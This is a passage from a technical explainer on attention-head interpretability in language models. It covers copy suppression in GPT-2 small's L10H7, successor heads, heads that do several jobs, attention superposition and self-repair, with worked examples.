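The weights describe the head's attention less exactly than its output. On real text, McDougall and colleagues took the tokens the head attends to most and kept only the part of each key that lies along the effective embedding. The median attention on those tokens fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Keeping only the part of the query that lies along the unembedding vector also reduced attention a lot in many cases. Something else in the residual stream helps direct the head's attention, but they could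 not identify it.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

The weights tests show that L10H7 can suppress copying, and the sample shows that it does so where it matters most, but neither measures how much of the head's total effect copy suppression explains. McDougall and colleagues designed the *copy-suppression-preserving ablation* (CSPA) to measure this. It removes everything from the head's output except what the three steps predict. If the model's output barely changes, the three steps describe the head well.

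The ablation restricts the head's attention-weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens in two ways. The QK half keeps the vectors from the 5% of context tokens that the model, according to the logit lens, considers likeliest to come next, and replaces the others with their averages. The OV half cuts each vector $r_s$ from a source token $s$ down to its component along that token's unembedding direction $\hat u_s$, and keeps the component only if it is negative:

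$$r_s\;\to\;\min(r_s\cdot\hat u_s,\,0)\;\hat u_s$$

In "All's fair in love and", "love" is a likely next word, so it passes the filter. The head is then allowed to lower the score of "love", but not to raise the score of "war" or lower the score of "hate".

To score the result, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when the two are identical. If $\pi$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens and $\pi'$ is the distribution after an ablation,

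$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\sum_i \pi_i\,\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi'_i}$$

They averaged this over OpenWebText for the CSPA and for a plain mean ablation (MA) of the head's direct effect, and defined

$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\overline D_{\mathrm{CSPA}}}{\overline D_{\mathrm{MA}}}$$

The value is 1 if the restricted head does exactly what the full head does, and 0 if it is no better than an average output. Here is an example with made-up probabilities:

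| | "war" | "love" | All other tokens | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Head mean-ablated | 45% | 40% | 15% | 0.0915 |
| Only copy suppression kept | 57% | 24% | 19% | 0.0046 |

The effect explained is 1 − 0.0046/0.0915, or 95%. Suppose we add another completion on which the head does something unrelated to copy suppression, so that both ablations give a divergence of 0.020. The averages over the two completions are then 0.0558 for mean ablation and 0.0123 for the CSPA, and the effect explained is 78%. Averaging the two completions' separate scores, 95% and 0%, would give about 48%. Because the formula averages the divergences before dividing, completions where the head has a large effect count for much more than those where it has little.

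CSPA explained 76.9% of L10H7's effect. With only the OV restriction, it explained 81.1%, and with only the QK restriction, 95.2%. McDougall and colleagues also sorted the completions into a hundred groups by how much damage mean ablation did, and CSPA explained 88.1% of the effect in the group with the most damage.

So limiting what the head writes loses 18.9 percentage points, while limiting where it attends loses only 4.8. Part of the larger loss is probably because the head also suppresses variants of the attended word, and the ablation lets it write in only one direction for each token. The QK loss is small partly because that filter is loose. In a context of 1,000 tokens, 5% leaves 50, so the result shows that the head acts on tokens the model predicts as relatively likely, but not that it selects the most likely ones.

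### What the 76.9% leaves out

McDougall and colleagues tried a stricter version of the attention test, which leaves the OV circuit unchanged but recalculates the head's attention to each token using only that token's unembedding direction in the query. This version explained only 25%. They then allowed for related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, which raised the figure to 61%.

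The researchers looked at the 57 completions out of 6,000 where this improved version still differed most from the real model. In 39 of them, the head attended most to a capitalised word. They think the head was suppressing predictions of proper nouns that the calculation missed, rather than doing an unrelated job. Either way, they acknowledge that their account describes the kind of situation in which the head acts but doesn't predict how strongly it will act.

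The result also depends on the use of KL divergence. When the calculation used the model's loss instead, the CSPA recovered 82% of the average change in loss over all completions, but only 45% of the average absolute change, where increases on one completion can't cancel decreases on another.

One reason for the gap is that the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, however small that is. If the right token has a probability of 0.0001 and the head doubles it to 0.0002, the loss falls by 0.69, which is a lot, but the KL divergence hardly changes. The CSPA discards such effects because it keeps only what the head does to tokens that already look likely. McDougall and colleagues also found almost as many completions where L10H7 does harm as where it helps, so its average benefit and the 45% figure depend on both kinds.

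The measure also needs a baseline, since a score of 76.9% would mean little if any head could reach it. When the same ablations were applied to every head in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, L10H7 scored highest, but many other heads also kept more than 50% of their effect. This suggests that copy suppression describes L10H7 clearly better than it describes its neighbours, but by a smaller margin than the 76.9% score alone implies.

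Finally, the formula counts only the head's direct effect on the logits. The paper traces up to half of its indirect effect to L11H10, another copy-suppressing head in the next layer, because L11H10 has less to suppress once L10H7 has lowered a prediction. If a researcher ablates L10H7, L11H10 will often make up for part of the lost suppression, which is one form of self-repair.

### One account for two older names

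Earlier researchers had given such heads two names, each based on a narrow test. Wang and colleagues found L10H7 and L11H10 in the IOI circuit and called them negative name mover heads because they lower the logit of the right name. This was puzzling, since the heads make the model worse at the task. They guessed that lowering the right name's logit helps the model "hedge" and avoid a very high loss when it is wrong.

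Olsson and colleagues had found heads in large models that lower the logit of the token an induction head would raise. McDougall and colleagues call them *anti-induction heads*.

Copy suppression accounts for both. In IOI sentences, the name mover heads in layer 9 predict "Mary", and the negative heads then attend to "Mary" and lower that prediction. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name movers' output, as the negative heads receive it, with the name movers' output on sentences containing unrelated names. If the negative heads depend on the prediction of "Mary", they should stop attending more to "Mary" than to "John". The gap between the two attention weights shrank to 0.08 for L10H7 and to 0.0006 for L11H10.

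Similarly, when a random sequence repeats, induction heads predict the next token, and a copy-suppressing head attends to that token's earlier occurrence and lowers its logit. L10H7 scored higher than every other head in GPT-2 small on both anti-induction with random tokens and copy suppression in IOI sentences. The two scores were also correlated across heads in several models, but only among heads with positive scores on both measures, which is weaker evidence than a correlation over all heads. Still, a head with a rule for names would not be expected to act on random tokens.

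One part of the IOI account is incomplete. When the name movers' contribution to L10H7's attention is split into a part along the unembedding vector of "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part is slightly more important. The negative heads clearly respond to the name movers, but the prediction of "Mary" is only part of what they respond to.

### The same operation hurts one model and helps another

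In GPT-2 small, copy suppression lowers the logit difference on IOI, but not enough to change the model's top answer. Merullo and colleagues repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 medium and found that copy suppression raises the logit difference there. The model's negative mover head, L19H1, attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. For example, in a prompt where Matthew and Robert have fun at school and Robert then gives away a ring, the head lowers the logit for "Robert" but not for "Matthew". In their path patching, L19H1 contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

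Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that copy-suppression heads help with IOI in the Pythia models too. They used the CSPA to detect these heads, counting a head if it had a direct effect on the task and an effect explained of more than 10%. That threshold is lenient, since many ordinary heads in GPT-2 small pass 50%. They explain the change of sign by saying that both names are already strong predictions when these heads act, and the heads then lower the prediction for the name that occurs most often.

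A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that a head lowers a name by 3 logits when it puts all its attention on that name, and that the sentence mentions Mary once and John twice. In GPT-2 small, the name movers have already favoured "Mary", so suppose the head puts 80% of its attention on "Mary" and 10% on each "John". It lowers Mary by 2.4 and John by 0.6, so the logit difference (Mary minus John) falls by 1.8. If earlier layers have instead raised both names equally, each mention gets a third of the attention, and the head lowers Mary by 1 and John by 2. The logit difference then rises by 1, although the head's weights are the same in both cases.

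Real heads don't always split their attention this evenly. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selects, in each of three models, the head whose mean ablation most weakens the preference for the right name. That head put 93% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name in the 160-million-parameter model, 34% in the 410-million-parameter model and 53% in the one-billion-parameter model. All three heads lowered the repeated name's logit. Because the method picks whichever head helps most, it can't show whether other negative heads in these models do harm.

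It is also uncertain whether L19H1 performs all three steps. Merullo and colleagues showed that it lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, but didn't test whether an earlier prediction of "Robert" draws its attention. Tracing its queries, they found three heads that mostly don't influence the other mover heads, and two of these had no obvious attention pattern. GPT-2 medium may well contain both kinds of negative head, because McDougall and colleagues report that two of the three heads that count most against the right answer on IOI in this model are the ones that stand out in their attention test.

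A label taken from one task can misdescribe what a head does. "Negative name mover" suggests that the head deals with names, but L10H7 also acts on "Adobe" and on random tokens. The label also suggests that the head works against the right answer, but whether it does depends on what the earlier layers have predicted. A circuit search limited to components that promote the right answer would miss L10H7 in GPT-2 small but keep the heads that do the same thing in Pythia. Comparing the two circuits would then show a difference between the models even though the heads perform the same operation.

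How active the head is also depends on the task. When Merullo and colleagues asked GPT-2 medium about the colours of objects, L19H1 put most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, a common sign of an inactive head. It usually put less than 5% of its attention on the relevant colour words and contributed only about 1% of the logit difference. It still lowered the logits of colour words when they forced it to attend to them. A researcher who saw only the colour task would have had little reason to call it a negative head.

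A head that lowers a token's logit is not necessarily a specialist in suppression. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several right answers, where a model has to produce new answers and avoid repeating earlier ones. It classifies a head as promoting or suppressing a token if the logit the head gives that token is more than one standard deviation above or below an average for the layer. Most heads contributed moderately to both promotion and suppression. Because the threshold is relative, a head can count as suppressing a token just by raising it much less than other heads do. Even so, many heads lower a token now and then, and L10H7 is unusual because lowering tokens is most of what it does.

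### Why would such heads form?

McDougall and colleagues describe what L10H7 does in the trained model and offer three hypotheses about why training produces such heads, all of which they call speculative.

The hypothesis closest to Wang and colleagues' guess is that negative heads reduce overconfidence. Raising the probability of a prediction from 95% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.04 if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the loss rises by about 1.6, because the probability left for everything else shrinks from 5% to 1%. A head that trims very confident predictions would therefore lower the average loss unless those predictions are almost always right. Consistent with this hypothesis, L10H7 spreads out the model's output distribution and reduces a measure of overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite. This might be a side effect, though, since lowering a leading prediction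 usually spreads out the distribution, whatever the reason for lowering it.

Another possibility is that early heads learn a crude rule, that words in the text are likely to recur, and negative heads form later to correct it. The rule produces errors like "All's fair in love and love." McDougall and colleagues proposed testing this idea by checking when the two kinds of head appear in training. *Copying Before Suppression* finds that copying of the repeated name comes first and suppression develops later, as the hypothesis predicts.

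The remaining hypothesis is that negative heads counteract a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. In these models, a token's embedding raises the logit of that same token. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were all in such models, but they also found weaker ones in Pythia, which has separate matrices, so this can't be the whole explanation.

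The exceptions in the OV test fit all three hypotheses, so they do not help distinguish between them. Function words have smaller unembedding vectors than the average token, which may make the model less confident about them and also weakens the tendency to repeat them. One occurrence of "the" also gives almost no information about whether it will appear again, so there is no copying for a later head to correct.

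*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) examines the question in a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and no MLP, trained to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were about 4.7 apart on average, the two heads divided the range of numbers between them. When the average gap was about 2.2, one head ended up copying every number, while the other, with a similar attention pattern, had a negative OV diagonal for every number. The heads kept these roles after further training on the more widely spaced lists.

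The suppressing head made the sorting model slightly more confident, the reverse of the effect in GPT-2. When Urdshals and Urdshals mean-ablated the head, accuracy stayed the same, the loss rose slightly, and the output became more spread out. They suggest that copy suppression adjusts the copying head in whichever direction lowers the loss, which means less confidence in GPT-2, where copying is often wrong, and more in the sorting model, where copying is nearly always right.

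This only partly disagrees with the overconfidence hypothesis, because both treat the head as a correction to copying. The comparison is also loose, because L10H7 in GPT-2 small comes after the heads that copy and can respond to their predictions, whereas the sorting model's two heads are in the same layer. The suppressing head therefore receives nothing from the copying head. It has the negative OV diagonal of a copy-suppression head but lacks the first of the three steps.

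## Checking a head for second jobs

The successor score covers a few hundred columns of a matrix with about 50,000. It doesn't measure what L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B writes when it attends to "Defense" or "because", and ordinary text has far more words like these than months and numerals. To find out what else a head does, researchers run the model on ordinary text, find where the head improves the prediction, and sort those places by what the head appears to be doing.

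### Where L12H0 helps on ordinary text

Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random 512-token passages from the Pile, the large, mixed text collection used to train the model. At each of the roughly 65,000 positions, they replaced L12H0's direct effect with its average over the same passages and measured how much worse the model predicted the actual next token.

They selected positions in two ways. In a *winning case*, ablating L12H0 lowers the logit of the correct token more than ablating any other head does. In a *loss-reducing case*, ablating L12H0 raises the loss. Winning cases all count equally, but loss-reducing cases are weighted by how much the loss rises, so one position where it rises by 2 counts as much as forty where it rises by 0.05.

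They then sorted the positions using four rules, which compare the next token with the tokens that L12H0 attends to most:

| Behaviour | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The next token is the successor of one of the five most attended tokens | "14- and" continues with "15" |
| Acronym | The next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most attended token | "Microsoft Test Manager (" continues with "MT" |
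| Copying | The next token has occurred before and is one of the five most attended tokens | The head attends to "Virginia", and "Virginia" comes next |
| Greater-than | Succession doesn't apply, but the next token comes later in a sequence than one of the five most attended tokens | The head attends to "first", and "third" comes next |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total loss reduction and the other three behaviours together for 33.1%, while the remaining 28.7% matched none of the rules. Succession was also the most common behaviour among the winning cases, followed by acronyms and greater-than.

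Almost none of the winning cases were copying, although copying made up about a tenth of the loss reduction. L12H0 probably helps a little with copying while other heads help more, so it rarely comes first. A count of winning cases tends to miss any job that a head shares with stronger heads.

The shares also depend on which of the head's effects the researcher removes. Gould and colleagues repeated the test with *resampling ablation*, which replaces the head's output with its output on randomly chosen other text. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the four shares from 100%:

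| Effect removed | Succession | Acronym | Greater-than | Copying | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 35% |
| Total | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% | 46% |
| Indirect | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% | 73% |

Gould and colleagues conclude that L12H0's influence on later components matters little for succession. The bottom row also shows that the four behaviours explain little of that influence. One passage in their paper describes the main ablation in terms that would fit the indirect effect, but they almost certainly measured the direct effect, because 38.2% is close to the direct figure here and far from the indirect one.

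The rules are approximate because they check where the head attended and what came next, but not what the head wrote. A common word such as "the" could be among the five most attended tokens and also come next by coincidence, which would count as copying. The rules also miss one winning case that most people would call a kind of succession, "More than two-" followed by "thirds", because "thirds" is not on any of the eight lists. The test also excludes every position where the head makes the prediction worse, so it can't reveal a job that the head does badly.

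Gould and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting from 64 prompts in the Pile that require incrementing to continue a numbered list, a series of citations or a set of lettered points. L12H0 was the winning head in all 64. So the model relies on this head whenever it has to number the next item, but that is well under half of what the head does. A researcher who studied only numbered lists would have found consistent evidence for a successor head and no sign of its other jobs.

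### Why 38.2% and 76.9% are not on one scale

Copy suppression explains 76.9% of L10H7's effect, and succession explains 38.2% of L12H0's reduction in loss. The two percentages measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that L10H7 is twice as specialised.

The 76.9% is what remained after the CSPA, which removes everything a head does except one mechanism. Gould and colleagues left L12H0 intact and assigned each position's entire loss reduction to one label. If L12H0 attends to "14", raises the logit of "15" and also lowers the logit of an unrelated word that the model had ranked highly, both changes reduce the loss, and the labelling method counts both as succession. An ablation like the CSPA would keep only the change to "15".

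The labelling method is therefore more generous in this respect but less generous in others. It uses the loss, which gave a figure as low as 45% for L10H7, and it covers all the positions where L12H0 helps, including many where the head helps very little. These small effects may have no simple explanation, and together they could account for a good part of the 28.7%.

The sample in which 80% of completions met all three conditions for copy suppression is a closer comparison, since it also consists of real text sorted by behaviour. But that sample came only from the 5% of completions where L10H7 helps most, and the 80% is a share of completions rather than of loss. To compare the two heads properly, a researcher would have to build a succession-preserving ablation for L12H0, which keeps only the boost to the successor of each attended token, and score it by KL divergence on ordinary text.

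### Three jobs at three places in a prompt

Labels on ordinary text show that a head's jobs correlate with better predictions, while an intervention at a single position can show that the model needs each job. Researchers tried such an intervention on L1H4, a head in a four-layer attention-only transformer. An earlier circuit analysis had found that L1H4 acted as an induction head in one part of a prompt and as a rough previous token head in another.

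They first classified about five million of the head's attention patterns, one for each position in 5,000 samples of web text and code. The most common simple pattern was attention to the last few tokens, but a large share of the patterns fitted no category. They then wrote code-like prompts for three behaviours and forced the head to attend only to the marker at the start of the text at the position where it should act.

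The share of correct top predictions fell from 93% to 25% on the induction prompts, and from 100% to 4% on prompts where the head attends from one line break to an earlier one with deeper indentation. On the previous-token prompts it fell only from 100% to 80%, but the mean probability of the right token dropped from 0.87 to 0.40. The same intervention at other positions changed little, so the model depends on the head for a different reason in each kind of prompt. Because the prompts were built to show these behaviours, the results don't measure how often each one occurs.

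### Surveying every head in GPT-2 small

All these tests start from behaviours the researchers already had in mind. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead looked for behaviours in the data. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined outputs of the heads in each layer of GPT-2 small.

Each feature is a vector made up of one slice per head. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, that head's share of the feature is

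$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads, one of the researchers looked at the ten features with the largest shares and judged whether they were related. All ten were related for 14 heads, or 9.7%. Another 8 heads had only one or two exceptions, and 4 had features in exactly two groups. The remaining 118 heads, or 82%, had features of several unrelated kinds.

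To check that these groupings reflect real jobs, Kissane and colleagues tested L10H2 without the autoencoder. The head's autoencoder features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the random-looking characters in web addresses. They wrote prompts for both tasks and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating L10H2 raised the loss most on both tasks.

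The method also rediscovered known heads. Layer 9 features that make the next number or date more likely depend heavily on L9H1, the successor head. A layer 10 feature that makes a token already in the context less likely depends most on L10H7, the copy-suppression head. The autoencoder was trained without information about these heads, so its features independently support both labels.

Kissane and colleagues regard 90% as a lower bound on the share of heads with several jobs, because a head whose ten strongest features all fit one job could still have others. But the figure also depends on how broadly the annotator defines a job, and a broader definition would lower it. For example, all ten features of L5H10 raise the scores of words related to the surrounding topic. The annotator called the head polysemantic because the topics were unrelated, but acknowledged that someone else could reasonably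 call it a single "context" head.

Heads with the same label can behave differently. L5H1 and L5H5 are both induction heads, but Kissane and colleagues suspected from the heads' features that L5H1 needs a longer match. On random sequences, L5H1's average attention to the token that induction predicts was below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 when at least two did, while L5H5's was already 0.7 with one. When they changed the second-to-last matching token in real examples of longer matches, L5H1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. A researcher who ablated L5H1 on a task with one-token matches would probably conclude that induction heads don't matter for that task.

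### The 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured where the heads of a much larger model, Mistral-7B, attend. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads. Oskin recorded their attention from 102,400 positions in passages of four novels and sorted it into twelve operations by the token attended to. These include attending to the previous token, to tokens 2 to 8 back, to the induction target, to an earlier occurrence of the current word, and to content words at least 65 tokens back.

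About 60% of all attention went to attention sinks, which are tokens such as the first one in the text that heads attend to when they have nothing to contribute. Oskin excluded these and asked how much of each head's remaining attention went to its most common operation. For the median head, it was 23%. Almost no head was close to pure, but the result depends heavily on the categories:

| How Oskin grouped the attention | Result for the 1,024 heads |
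|---|---|
| Twelve operations | 1 near-pure, 18 mixed, 1,005 diffuse |
| The same, with distant function words such as "the" as a thirteenth | 1 near-pure, 91 mixed, 932 diffuse |
| Four broad families | 191 near-pure (all local), 159 mixing two families, 674 mixing local reading with distant content and function words |

The census is strong evidence that few heads in Mistral-7B attend in one simple way, but weaker evidence that they do several jobs. The word that a head like L10H7 suppresses might be 5, 30 or 200 tokens back, so the census would divide the head's attention among several operations and classify it as diffuse, even though one rule describes most of what it does. The census also measures only attention patterns, not what heads write. And a novel has much less for a successor head to act on than the Pile, with its citations and numbered lists.

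Oskin's results show that a diffuse head can have a stable function. He looked for the heads whose attention to earlier occurrences of the current word best predicted the model's next token. He chose sixteen heads using half of the novels and sixteen using the other half. Thirteen heads, all in layers 15 to 22, were in both sets. The token after the occurrence that these heads attended to matched the model's prediction more often than the token after the most recent occurrence. Oskin didn't ablate any heads, so these results show that the heads' attention helps predict the model's next token, but not that the model depends on it.

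### Units smaller and larger than a head

If most heads do several jobs, the reusable part may be something smaller than a head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe how to look for it. They use a sparse autoencoder to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Since an attention score is a product of one vector from each position, it then splits into a sum over pairs of features:

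$$\text{score}\approx\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\;f_i^\top W_{QK}\,g_j$$

Here $f_i$ is a feature at the position making the prediction, and $g_j$ is a feature at the position the head might attend to. Their activation strengths are $a_i$ and $b_j$. Each large term corresponds to a particular reason for the head to attend there. The sum omits a bias and the autoencoder's error.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, using a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The induction heads attended to "Sue" for two separate reasons. The current word is "Mary" and "Sue" came after "Mary" earlier, and both words are part of an aunt's name. The two reasons interacted little, so even on one prompt the label "induction head" covers more than one matching rule. Kamath and colleagues expect their labels for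 heads to hold only for the prompt they studied.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case in the same model, an early head that previous work had found measuring the length of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also connects the two tokens of years such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs, but the narrow line-length task had revealed only one of them. Even a job that looks simple may have unexpected limits, since the head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

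In *attention superposition*, several heads in a layer jointly perform an operation that is hard to see in any one of them, which is different from one head having several jobs. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that this helps a model when what a head should copy from one word depends on other words that the head is not attending to. Each head's output depends only on the words it attends to, so several heads have to combine their outputs to get the right answer.

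In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer, in which each feature could move between positions using any mixture of the layer's heads. They compared it with a version in which each feature had to use a single head. At the same reconstruction error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked seemingly unrelated words.

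This is suggestive, and Jermyn and colleagues called it a moderate update towards superposition, but they asked readers to treat their work as preliminary. Redundancy might also produce the gap. If a layer has several induction heads that each handle slightly different matches, a feature restricted to one head loses the others' contribution, even though each head makes sense by itself. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that they suspect attention superposition but have no confirmed example in a real language model.

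Luger and colleagues also point out that a head can do several jobs without any superposition. A neuron in an MLP writes in a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell which one caused the response. A head can write in many directions, so it can put the results for years in one and the results for line lengths in another, and later layers can tell them apart. The reusable part of such a head would be a *subspace*, a set of directions inside the head, and would not have to involve any other head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* applies this approach to the QK circuit and finds small subspaces in large language models where a high attention score comes from a match on a particular property, such as the category of a word.

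Kissane and colleagues' work on IOI shows an advantage of describing features instead of heads. Wang and colleagues had found that the induction heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified the signal. Three features in layer 5 suggested that it records only whether the name came before or after "and" in "John and Mary". Kissane and colleagues then changed the names, added text before the sentence and added more between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Feeding the model the induction layers' output from these altered sentences preserved 93% of the logit difference. Using output from sentences changed only by replacing "and" with "alongside" preserved 43%.

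### Heads that one description mostly covers

The argument for features is weaker for general-purpose heads. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different next token, such as one that predicts "board" after a repeat of "black". Luger and colleagues point out that current methods allow each feature to write in only one direction, so they divide succession into many features when it may be better to regard it as one behaviour. A list of features for "15", "third" and so on would describe each case correctly but would not show that L12H0 produces them all with the same weights.

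L10H7 is the best evidence that one description can cover most of what a head does. Another possible example is a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that selects the right option in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activated it most. The head also helps the model label the sentiment of a sentence and follow a dialogue between two speakers. In each case it copies something that earlier layers have marked as relevant, but different features do the marking. These features point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, so the head attends to them in nearly the same way. When the same analysis was applied to the early head with three jobs, starting from one year feature, it found only other features about years.

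Luger and colleagues think the multiple-choice head probably does one job, but they aren't fully convinced, because they have examined only a few examples and "relevant content" is too vague to test. A definition must be precise enough for some example to contradict it. Otherwise, a researcher can make any head seem to do one job by describing it broadly enough, or make almost every head seem to do several by using narrow enough categories.

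High precision isn't enough to show that a head has only one job, either. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from a country's name to a city that doesn't belong to it. They tested it on 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. On ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples didn't clearly fit this rule, and some weren't about places at all. The 98% score is unusually high for a head, but it came from sentences that the researchers wrote to test a single idea.

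## Measuring a head's importance when other heads compensate

One way to measure how much a task depends on a head is to ablate it and see how far the correct answer's logit falls. This works only if the rest of the model behaves as before. But later heads and MLP layers receive a changed residual stream and often produce different outputs, which tends to offset the drop in the logit. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

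In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, self-repair hides nearly all of the damage from ablating the name mover heads, the circuit's main source of the right name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference on their prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

### Suppressing less and copying more

When a researcher ablates the name movers, a negative head such as L10H7 compensates by suppressing less, because it has less to suppress. A backup head compensates by starting to copy "Mary" into the prediction in place of the name movers.

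McDougall and colleagues used the weights to work out how a name mover's output changes the attention of each later head. The two types respond in opposite ways when the name movers predict a token T:

| Head type | Response to name movers predicting T | Effect of attending to T |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to T | Lowers the logit of T |
| Backup | Attends less to T | Raises the logit of T |

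Ablating the name movers makes the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit less, while the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit more. Both changes increase the logit difference.

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that lies along Mary's unembedding vector from the input to the later heads' queries. This should have activated the backup heads if they were responding to the prediction of "Mary", but most of their contributions barely changed. The signal must lie mainly in some other direction, which the researchers did not identify.

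### Dividing up the repair

McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of the repair each component is responsible for. Let $x_c$ be the direct contribution of component $c$ to the logit difference in a normal run, and $y_c$ its contribution after the ablation. If $C$ is the set of components that come after the ablated heads, then

$$\text{share}(c)=\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_{i\in C}(y_i-x_i)}$$

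Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a researcher ablates a mover head worth 3 logits:

| Component | Before | After | Change | Share of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mover head (ablated) | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 | |
| Negative head | −1.5 | −0.3 | +1.2 | 60% |
| Backup head | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 40% |
| Logit difference | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | |

The measured loss is 1.0, a third of the mover head's contribution. The negative head accounts for most of the compensation, even though it works against the right answer both before and after the ablation.

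Each share is a fraction of the net repair, so it also depends on components that get worse. If another later head lost 0.5, the net repair would fall from 2.0 to 1.5, and the negative head's share would rise to 80% without any change in the head itself.

When the three name mover heads in the real circuit were ablated, 39% of the self-repair came from L10H7 and L11H10. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of this 39% to copy suppression, because they found that the name movers entirely control these two heads on IOI sentences. The other 61% came from heads that mostly behave like the heads in the backup row of the first table. These percentages apply to one task in one model.

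L11H10 also makes up for some of the suppression lost when L10H7 is ablated. McDougall and colleagues saw this when they removed L10H7's influence on later components but kept its direct effect on the logits. The two heads then suppressed the same predictions too much, which raised the loss, though to the researchers' surprise the KL divergence hardly changed. Ablating L10H7 alone therefore probably understates how much GPT-2 small relies on copy suppression.

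### From the hydra effect to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues, who found the backup name movers, suspected that these heads came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout, which rules out dropout as a general explanation.

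"The Hydra Effect" tests a model on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For every layer, it measures the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and the *total effect*, which is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and later layers are allowed to respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

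In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. Together, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers.

A component's total effect can be small because of either *erasure* or *self-repair*, as a toy model illustrates. Suppose the component adds 2 to the answer's logit. In erasure, a later component always writes the negative of whatever the first one writes, so the total is 0 with or without the first. In self-repair, the later component writes nothing while the first is working and 2 when it is missing, so the total is always 2. Ablating the first component changes nothing in either case, but the model favours the answer only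 in self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They defined

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

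Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely, even from token to token for a single head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the prediction improved when the head was removed.

Part of the repair needs no other head or neuron. Before the unembedding, layer norm divides the stream by a scale $S$ that depends on the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new scale $S'$ is lower and every remaining contribution grows:

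$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough indication because the ratio is so noisy.

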